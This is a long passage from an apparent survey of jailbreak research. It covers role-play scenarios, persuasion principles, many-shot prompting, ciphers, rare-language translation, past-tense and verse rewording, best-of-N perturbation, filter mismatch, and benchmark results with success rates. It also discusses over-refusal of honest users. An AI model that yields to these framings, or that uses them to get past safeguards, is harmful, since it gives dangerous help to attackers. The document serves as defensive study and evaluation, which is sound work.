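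The scenario and the closing instructions each had their largest effect when combined with the other. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points. Much of the effect of these role-play jailbreaks therefore came from the scenario and the closing instructions, which specified the answer, rather than from the character the model was told to play.

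The researchers also measured how differently each model's activations responded to a harmful request and to a harmless one on the same topic. In three of the models, when a setting overcame refusal, this difference stayed at 75–80% of its usual strength at the words of the request but fell to 9–14% at the markers just before the answer. When the model refused despite the setting, the difference at those markers was 26–30% of its usual strength.

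There is less evidence on fiction alone, since none of the four settings was a story. Franco found that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, complied when requests were framed with plausible roles, such as a researcher studying coercion, a compliance team modelling fraud or a novelist writing a violent scene. One-message persuasion and an automated search together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on requests involving psychological manipulation, 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime and 27.6% of those involving violence or gore. But the test did not compare these framings with matched alternatives, so it does not show how much of the effect was due to fiction.

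### Authority and ordinary persuasion

Some jailbreak prompts appeal to authority. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes prompts that cite real or invented experts to make an unsafe request look legitimate. Others invent a policy that appears to allow the request. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes one such technique, which the security company HiddenLayer published in 2025, as working on all major language models. That claim does not show how much the policy itself contributes, which would require testing the same request with and without it.

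In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested authority and 39 other persuasion techniques from social science. In a first experiment, GPT-3.5 refused all 42 harmful requests when they were worded plainly. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each request 20 times with each technique, producing 33,600 messages. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories of harm, while threats generally did worse.

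A second experiment used 50 requests and up to 400 persuasive messages for each, from ten rounds of 40 techniques. At least one message succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. GPT-4 judged the answers, and only its highest harmfulness score counted as a success. The same method failed on every request to Claude 1 and Claude 2 in three rounds. After three rounds, the success rate was 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5. This difference of one request is weak support for the paper's suggestion that more capable models may be easier to persuade.

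The Wharton School's experiments compared messages more closely. In a pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with objectionable requests from about a third to 72%. The much larger follow-up appeared in May 2026. Penn Today covered it that July in *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, after the US government's action against Fable 5 had drawn attention to jailbreaking.

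In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three models reasoned before answering. The researchers wrote two messages for each of seven principles of persuasion, one that used the principle and a control of similar length and tone that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance and message, 126,000 in all. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control messages to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

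| Principle | What the persuasive message adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An earlier answer to an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie or other shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert in place of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A sign that time is running out | 54% | 63% |
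| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A small favour done first | 24% | 31% |

A language model rated the answers on a three-level scale that separated partial answers from complete ones, and its ratings correlated well with those of two people (about 0.73). The design gives good evidence that persuasion had an effect, but not a reliable ranking of the principles, as the researchers warn. The control rates range from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same each time. Wording unrelated to the principle being tested could therefore affect the results more than persuasion did on average (16 points).

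The researchers also deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused requests and sometimes helped. That makes an effect easier to detect, but the 16-point effect may not carry over to requests that models almost always refuse, such as those for help with weapons.

The increase in the pilot had been nearly 40 points. Meincke and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the newer reasoning models and partly to the pilot's easier request, to insult the user. The second explanation is doubtful because, according to *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance in the pilot rose about as much for a drug request (from 38.5% to 76.5%) as for the insult (from 28.1% to 67.4%).

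Later in 2026, Franco tried a single persuasive message for each of the 7,826 harmful requests. It succeeded in 3.00% of cases against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 returned many empty answers, but it still had the lowest rate among messages that received a reply, at 0.69%, compared with 3.07% for Opus 4.8 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer model to write the messages for Fable 5.1, which may have inflated the difference. The results still suggest that a new release does not always resist persuasion better than the one before it.

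### Earlier answers and gradual escalation

A user can make it look as though the model has already been complying, instead of giving it a reason to comply. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with hundreds of fabricated examples of the behaviour they wanted. They found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples had the same proportional effect. A model learns from the conversation what kind of text to continue, and a long enough fake record can outweigh its training to refuse. The method became practical only once models could read very long prompts.

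In the Wharton study's test of the commitment principle, compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model had already answered just one easier question. Gradual escalation builds up a similar record of earlier answers, moving step by step from innocuous to harmful requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites earlier studies in which this succeeded in 84% to 94% of cases on average.

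Refusals in the conversation can have the opposite effect. In another experiment that Jordan cites, fabricated examples of refusal made attacks less successful. In a study of multilingual conversations, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal, compared with 54.7% otherwise. That comparison was not controlled, and the conversations that began with a refusal may have contained requests that were more obviously harmful.

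Jordan directly tested the effect of a refusal using door-in-the-face, a sales tactic in which someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. In each of 60 pairs of requests, the smaller one asked the model to name one institution that deserved a particular criticism, and the larger one asked for a complete ranking, presented as objectively correct. Nine commercial models answered each pair ten times, and an answer counted as compliant only if two judge models from other companies both marked it that way.

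After refusing a larger request, Claude Opus 5 complied with a smaller one 65.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. The same tactic lowered compliance from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even asking a harmless question on the same topic first lowered compliance in all nine models. The theory of Wolf and colleagues treats a model's own refusal as evidence for its well-behaved side, which fits the Gemini result but not the Opus 5 result. The questions were fairly mild, and the tactic did not significantly raise any model's compliance with requests drawn from public benchmarks.

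### Why stricter rules also refuse honest users

Novelists, nurses and security staff make genuine requests that resemble these framings. A nurse may need to know which dose of a common medicine is dangerous, and someone who wants to poison a relative can ask in the same words. A model trained to refuse such questions whenever the user claims to be a nurse will also refuse real nurses.

Suppose 1,000 people say they are nurses and ask about dangerous doses, and ten of them intend harm. A model that refuses nine of those ten and 5% of the rest turns away about 50 honest people, more than five for every dangerous person it stops. This ratio gets worse as harmful intent becomes rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same.

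When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the models' activations back towards those for a prompt without the scenario, the models again refused harmful requests. Refusal of the matched harmless requests also rose, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma, a side effect similar to that of Claude v1.3's training against role-play.

Developers have nevertheless reduced the most obvious over-refusals. Jordan reports that six commercial models achieved near-perfect results on the classic test sets of harmless requests that sound alarming. Those sets are public, so good results may partly reflect training on similar examples. They also consist of single requests, so they don't measure how a model treats a nurse midway through a long, complicated conversation.

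One way to be less strict with honest users is to judge what an answer would provide, regardless of its topic or framing. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, and had them rewritten as requests to explain the same subject. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 on all four. The test left out the most harmful category of requests, but it suggests that current models can often discuss a subject without giving users the means to act on it, which is enough for many novelists.

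But an explanation can still contain the harmful part. Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's answers that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, then gave the requested content anyway. One began by refusing because the behaviour would be emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A developer who trains a model to explain instead of refuse also has to train it which details to leave out.

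### Models that reason before they answer

Some developers train models to reason about written safety rules before replying, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. This gives a model a chance to recognize that a story or a flattering remark doesn't change the request. Models in the Wharton study sometimes did, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up."

Reasoning models were also harder to persuade than GPT-4o mini had been in the pilot, but persuasion still raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The comparison with GPT-4o mini does not isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the newer models differ from it in many other ways. Recognising a danger may not be enough to stop a model from complying. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which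 role-playing models gave harmful answers even though their reasoning acknowledged the risk.

### Testing one technique at a time

A matched pair of messages can show that one change made a particular model more or less likely to comply, but it is much weaker evidence about the technique in general. Jordan notes that retreating from a refused request ranked near the bottom in earlier tests that imitated it in a single message, without any actual refusal. When the model had actually refused first, the technique produced a gain of 36.5 percentage points on Opus 5. Claude 2 likewise looked highly vulnerable to the personas tested by Shah and colleagues, with a rate of 61%, but had a rate of 0% against the persuasion tested by Zeng and colleagues. The two studies also used different requests and judging standards, so their results cannot show that personas were the stronger method.

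Such experiments can also underestimate attackers, who can combine techniques. In the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, some parts of a framing had little effect alone but a large effect alongside the others. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Some used a single technique and others combined several. Nine relied on methods such as role-play, injected instructions and odd strings of characters, and the other 19 used ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer.

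## Experiments on encoded, translated and reworded requests

Suppose the reader of the detective novel asks the publisher's chatbot, "Xip eje ju?" Moving every letter back one place in the alphabet turns this into "Who did it?" This is a Caesar cipher, one of the oldest and best-known ciphers. It appears many times in a large chat model's training text, so the model may decode the question and answer it. But nearly all the requests the model was trained to refuse were in ordinary sentences, and a simple filter that looks for questions about a murderer would miss this one.

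Translating a request into a rare language, changing its tense or rewriting it in verse can have a similar effect to encoding it, though each leaves more of the request readable. All of these methods rely mainly on mismatched generalization, which means that the model understands more kinds of text than its refusal training covers.

Experimenters who disguise a request also have to check that the model understood it. A model that misreads the request neither refuses nor helps, and anyone who counts only refusals will mistake its reply for a jailbreak.

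### Ciphers and rare languages

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested ciphers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 199 requests in each of 11 unsafe subject areas. GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers to plain English requests about crime. When the same requests were written in a Caesar cipher, 73.4% of its answers were unsafe, and when they were in Morse code, 55.3% were. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and people who checked its verdicts on crime found them 96.3% accurate.

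Besides using a cipher, each prompt gave GPT-4 the role of a cipher expert and included three enciphered examples of harmful answers. When the researchers used harmless examples instead, the rate of unsafe answers for the Caesar cipher fell to 25.6%. When they gave the role and the harmful examples in plain English, 70.9% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 1.0% when they left out the role. The role and harmful examples worked about as well without a cipher as with one, so much of the effect came from the framing.

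Translation is a cleaner test because it needs no role or examples. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and labelled the replies by hand. The requests succeeded 1% of the time in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The rate did not exceed 15% in any of the eight languages with more training text. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that worked in at least one of the four languages with the least training text, which gives the attacker four tries.

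GPT-4 was also less competent in rare languages. About two thirds of its replies to requests in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, and it sometimes took a request for a computer script to mean a script for a play.

The same study tested the file encoding that had drawn forbidden answers from GPT-4 34% of the time in the tests by Wei and colleagues. This time it succeeded on 0.19% of requests. The two studies used different requests, but Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have protected GPT-4 against that encoding in the meantime, though any such protection did not extend to Zulu.

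More recent tests of disguised text show that a fall in refusals can be misleading. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with digits in place of some letters, using 200 harmful requests in each form. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters. Counting every non-refusal as a success would give a jailbreak rate of about 75% for the latter.

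Of all replies to the romanised Arabic requests, 64.2% had nothing to do with the request. No combination of model and rewriting produced specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of replies.

Translation into a widely used language has less effect. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests in five wordings to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Translation into Chinese significantly raised the rate of unsafe answers only for GPT-4o mini, from 7.6% to 13.5%. It roughly halved the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 14.9% to 7.8%.

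### Tense and verse

Rewording a request in plain English can also get it past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) replaced direct requests with questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. They used GPT-3.5 to write 20 versions of each of 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as successful if any version worked. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, a single version worked 57% of the time.

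The future tense was less effective, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training data may contain a larger number of harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models may classify questions about history as harmless.

The second explanation points to a difficulty with the experiment. Asking how people once did something is partly a different question from asking how to do it, and a general historical answer may be appropriate. Judges can disagree about such answers. The figure for GPT-4o was 88% when GPT-4 judged the answers, but 65% when a Llama model did.

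The researchers easily closed this particular gap by training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero. But the model also refused more borderline harmless requests, up from 3% before the training to 6% with the 2% mixture and 22% with the 5% mixture.

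In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems containing harmful requests and sent them to 25 models. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and all 20 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also had another model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse. This test gives better evidence of the effect of verse because each poem can be compared with its prose original. The success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

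The effect of verse varied widely between developers. It raised the rate of harmful answers from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers less often when requests were in verse (0.6%) than when they were in prose (2.3%).

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) found a similar effect on the open model Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 563 of 1,200 prompts in verse and 125 of 1,197 in prose. However, the instructions for writing the poems included finding a way to mask the original request, so part of the effect may come from concealment, which is also possible in prose.

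Several members of the poetry group then tested five other literary and scholarly styles on 31 mostly newer models (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*). The original prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Resistance to verse did not carry over to the other styles. Prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in both studies, succeeded 0.6% of the time in verse and 25.5% in the other styles. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 8.9% and 55.6%.

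These rewritings disguised the request in a different style and also framed it as an analytical task whose solution was the harmful answer. The judges had instructions to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, which may have raised the rates.

A milder rewording had much less effect. When Zhou and colleagues turned requests into indirect or hypothetical questions, the rate of unsafe answers did not rise significantly for any of the five models they tested. For DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 18.9% to 6.8%.

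### Random changes, tried many times

An attacker can also try many random variations of a request instead of designing a good disguise. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had a program make small random changes to the letters and capitals of a request and keep sending new versions until one worked. They used 159 harmful requests and checked by hand every answer that the automatic judge flagged. With up to 10,000 versions per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 versions, they succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a cost of $9.

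After 500 tries, changed requests had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unchanged ones, depending on the model, so repetition alone did not explain the successes. But when the researchers resent a successful version, it worked only about 20% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues also found that they could predict the success rate after N tries with a power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

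Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many tries halves the logarithm of the success rate, which is the same as taking the square root of the rate. A rate of 25% would become 50% after ten times as many tries, and 71% after a hundred times as many. From the first 1,000 tries with text, the researchers could forecast the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

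*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Averaging over requests with different chances of success can by itself produce a similar curve. The curve would then depend on the mixture of requests as well as on the model, so a forecast from one set of requests might not hold for another.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on three open models from 2024. A hundred random versions succeeded on 62% to 92% of requests. When each model had to assess the request before answering it, the success rate was at most 3%.

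### The capability threshold

To answer an enciphered request, a model has to decode it. Yuan and colleagues checked by hand how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to 50 requests in Morse code and 50 in a Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 gave no sensible replies, while GPT-4 replied sensibly to 86% of the Morse code requests and 94% of the Caesar cipher ones. This suggests that a weak model does no harm because it can't decode the request, while a stronger one decodes it and complies unless its safety training covers that form of text.

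A model that reasons about the decoded text might then refuse again. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training the company's o-series models to reason in this way. The Decoder reports the company's example, in which o1 decodes a message, recognises a request for illegal payment methods and refuses. OpenAI chose this single example, so it shows that such a refusal is possible but not how common it is.

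Even without this kind of reasoning, a model can understand encoded requests and still refuse harmful ones. Claude 2 replied sensibly to 96% of requests in numerical character codes, and none of its replies was unsafe.

Bin Safi found that models below the threshold often understand more than their answers suggest. One test asked models to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options. Qwen3-4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the romanised Arabic requests, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Yet when answering those requests, it refused only 5% and mostly produced off-topic text. A model may therefore be able to decode a request when asked to, but fail to do so when answering it.

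The same study includes three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, which allows a comparison within one family. In the original scripts, all three refused at least 93% of the requests. They refused far fewer of the rewritten ones:

| Model size | Arabic in Latin letters | Hindi in Latin letters | English with digits for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 56% | 59% | 46% |
| 4 billion parameters | 24% | 26% | 32% |
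| 27 billion parameters | 74% | 86% | 78% |

The middle model refused least often for all three rewritings. The largest model also gave harmful answers to romanised Arabic more often than any other model in the study, though the rate was only 4%. Its better understanding seems to have led to both more refusals and slightly more harmful answers. It is less clear why the smallest model refused more often than the middle one. Very small models may refuse text that looks odd, which Bisconti and colleagues suggest is why some small models resisted verse.

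A model's size is a poor predictor of how it responds to verse and other styles. In the larger poetry test, the attack success rate rose with size in the GPT-5 family, from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest, but fell with size among OpenAI's open models, from 23.3% for the smaller to 8.9% for the larger. Galisai and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the larger Claude Opus 4.6, but that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4.

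Models don't need to decode a request reworded in the past tense, and this rewording succeeded on 82% of requests to Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini. The capability threshold therefore explains the cipher results fairly well, but for requests in readable English, the developer's safety training seems to matter more than the model's size.

Reasoning did not reliably solve that problem either. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, putting requests to o1-preview in the past tense worked for 78% of them, as judged by GPT-4. Summaries of the model's reasoning show that it often identified a request as potentially harmful, then treated it as a question about history. However, its answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, and some would have been of little use to an attacker.

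### A strong model behind a weaker filter

A classifier that screens requests also needs to be capable enough to decode a cipher. If the chat model can decode it and the classifier cannot, the classifier lets the request through and the chat model may answer it. Ball and colleagues based their impossibility proof on an extreme version of this mismatch.

A filter can also miss a harmful request that it can interpret. OpenAI's filters for the o1 models blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% of those in the past tense. The filters had probably learned to recognise harmful requests mainly in their direct form, since the change of tense is unlikely to have made the requests too difficult to understand.

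One remedy is to decode the text first. Bin Safi had five models rewrite each request in its original script and then answer the rewritten version. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's refusals rose from 34% to 86% for Hindi in Latin letters. The gains were smaller for romanised Arabic, which has no standard spelling and is harder to decode. When a model mistook a harmful word for a harmless one, it usually gave a harmless answer. But an attacker could deliberately write text that the decoding step gets wrong.

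A developer could put the same step in front of a classifier, but would have to decide which disguises to look for. Yuan and colleagues invented a random substitution alphabet, which GPT-4 could not use even with more than ten examples. But they cite later work in which models followed invented codes that replaced whole words. A decoder with a fixed list of known ciphers would miss these codes.

Zhang and colleagues standardised capitals and spacing before screening, but this did not make any of the randomly altered versions of a request identical.

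Zhang and colleagues also compared a self-check, in which the model assesses a request and answers it in the same response, with a separate classifier. For Google's Gemma 2, the self-check stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but 12 of the 100 requests succeeded at least once in a hundred tries. The separate classifier stopped 95.6% of tries but failed on only 10 requests, because it repeatedly missed the same few. The self-check gives a new verdict on every try, so an attacker can repeat a request until the verdict is wrong. They recommend a separate check that gives the same verdict every time, but did not measure how many harmless requests it would block.

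Another option is to monitor the chat model's internal activity, since the model must decode a request before it can give a harmful answer. Bin Safi cites a 2026 study by Aziz and colleagues, which found that models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests in low-resource languages, even though refusals had collapsed.

But signals found with ordinary text may not carry over to disguised text. When Bin Safi removed the refusal direction found with Arabic script from one Gemma 2 model, the model complied with all 17 of the romanised Arabic requests it had refused. Removing the direction found with ordinary English changed only 12 of its 41 refusals of English with digits for letters. The other 29 refusals seem to have depended on something else in the model. The test covered refusal, not the separate signal for harm, but it gives developers a reason to test an internal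 monitor on disguised text before relying on it.

### Judging the answers

Testing each request in one wording can make a model look safer than it is. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one of four rewordings. No single rewording was consistently the worst. For two of the models, the researchers also sent the original wording five times with the models' random choice of words turned off. No verdict changed from safe to unsafe, so the new unsafe answers from those models were due to the rewording. Models also refused between 6% and 18% of harmless requests in at least one new wording after answering them in the original.

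An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the disguise. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates from two automatic judges differed by up to 40 percentage points on the same disguised requests. In their most successful attack on a model with the self-check, 67 of 100 requests drew an answer that counted as harmful, but only 24 drew one with usable details.

A low success rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the requests rather than refused them. Maple and colleagues give this as one possible reason why three of the eight open models they tested produced fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. If so, a later version that understands disguised requests better could be less safe, even with the same refusal training.

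Most of these experiments also leave out some of the protection around a commercial model. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Their test did not measure whether a provider would notice thousands of garbled versions of one request from a single account. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, including those with the strongest safeguards.

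## Benchmarks that run many techniques side by side

The experiments on persuasion, ciphers and verse each used different requests, models and judges. A benchmark removes some of these differences by applying many techniques to one set of requests, sending the resulting prompts to the same models and judging every answer by the same rules.

Two large benchmarks appeared in 2026. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, tested only open-weight models on a broad range of harms. FAR.AI tested commercial models with their developers' safeguards in place, but only on weapons and cyberattacks.

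### Eleven attacks on eight open models

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues started from about 12,000 prompts in the consortium's public safety tests. They sent these to twelve models and kept the prompts that drew unsafe answers from at least two. Among those, they favoured prompts that most models had answered safely, because a jailbreak can only overcome a safeguard that exists. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts for each of eleven kinds of harm, 264 in all.

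The researchers sent the prompts to eight models, first in their original form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They used twelve techniques but left one out of the analysis because of a problem with the automated judge. Their main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain prompts − share of safe answers to jailbreaks

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with plain prompts to 18.65% with jailbreak attacks. Role-play and templates were the most effective type of attack, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer in a structured format, reached 32.8%. Encoding and Unicode tricks, direct commands to override the rules, and small alterations to the text fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, only slightly above plain prompts.

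Attacks that gave the model a reason to answer, or a form to fill in, therefore did better than attacks that changed how the request looked. That fits the experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which the scenario and the instructions about the answer accounted for most of the attack's success. But some of the models may simply have been unable to decode the encoded prompts.

The effect also varied with the kind of harm:

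| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers to plain prompts | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

Maple and colleagues explain the large gaps at the top of the table by the fact that models refuse nearly every plain request about violent crime, which leaves many refusals for a jailbreak to overturn. Each plain rate is based on only 192 answers, though, from 24 prompts given to eight models, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three answers.

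### The models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain prompts, so their resilience gaps were negative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.3 points, and the three smallest models in the test averaged about 21 points.

Maple and colleagues found that larger models were more robust, but they call this finding preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped to generate the prompts for one attack and select the settings for the others, which may have inflated the gap between it and the larger models. In a larger comparison, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) found only a weak link between a model's scores on capability tests and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation.

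A negative gap has several possible causes. The model may have misunderstood the rewritten prompt, or the judge may have missed a disguised harmful answer. The model may also have recognised the jailbreak. Developers can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless, and such a model can score better with the attack than without it. The benchmark's results cannot distinguish between these causes.

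A negative gap also doesn't mean that a model is hard to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested, including terrorism and cyberattacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to the Kimi model in the MLCommons test, complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under one attack.

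An average over many attacks can hide a model's weakness to one of them. If a model always failed against one of eleven equally common attacks and never against the other ten, its average failure rate would be 9%. That is lower than the 11.08% for plain prompts in the MLCommons benchmark, yet anyone who knew that one attack could get an answer every time.

### How often the judge was wrong

The MLCommons judge is a group of language models that scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One scale measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other measures whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer can be unsafe because it endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it, or because it explains how while condemning the crime.

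Maple and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 answers. The judge marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which leads to more false alarms.

These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole, so nobody can use them to correct the published results. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report 37.9% unsafe answers even if every answer were safe, but the benchmark's total under attack was only 18.65%. Most likely, the 859 answers included more borderline cases, while the benchmark included many plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

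The human labels have limits as well. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed closely on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88 out of 1. They agreed less about whether an answer treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) or gave practical help (0.63). One person labelled the rest.

Maple and colleagues warn against reading the unsafe rates as precise figures. They instead grade each model relative to a reference model, which cancels errors that affect all models equally but not errors that affect some models more, for example because the judge struggles with long answers or unusual formats.

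### Combining techniques

A determined attacker would combine techniques, and FAR.AI built its AI Security Leaderboard around that possibility. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill in
- 21 additions, such as a persona or an appeal to authority
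- 17 transformations, such as encodings or turning text into an image
- 6 follow-up messages, which the attacker sends after the first answer

The researchers allowed at most one transformation per jailbreak because models often cannot make sense of text that has been transformed several times. That still left more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500.

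The benchmark tests these techniques on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests openly state a harmful purpose, and the other half ask for technical details with little legitimate use, without giving a purpose. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and mostly agreed that they were harmful, but were less sure about some on chemistry and explosives.

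Sending every combination with every request to four models would have taken more than two million conversations. Timm and colleagues therefore tested the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

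The first stage discards most weak combinations with little testing. If tries are independent, a combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, while one that works 25% of the time has an 11% chance.

The results for the four main models, tested in July 2026, fall into two groups:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
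|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert built them from a small set of techniques that had worked in the past, without tailoring them to any model. Random combinations often included techniques that made no difference or reduced the chance of success, so adding more techniques does not necessarily make a jailbreak stronger.

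Random and expert combinations tended to do best against the same models in the same domains. Their success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. A developer could therefore find many of a model's weak points with a cheap automated search, without hiring experts.

Grok and Gemini did poorly except in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Filters may be the reason. When the researchers sent plain biology requests, each provider's filters blocked more than 80% of them before the model could answer. For plain cyber requests, the filters blocked none of those sent to Grok and Gemini, at least 80% of those sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and all of those sent to Fable 5.

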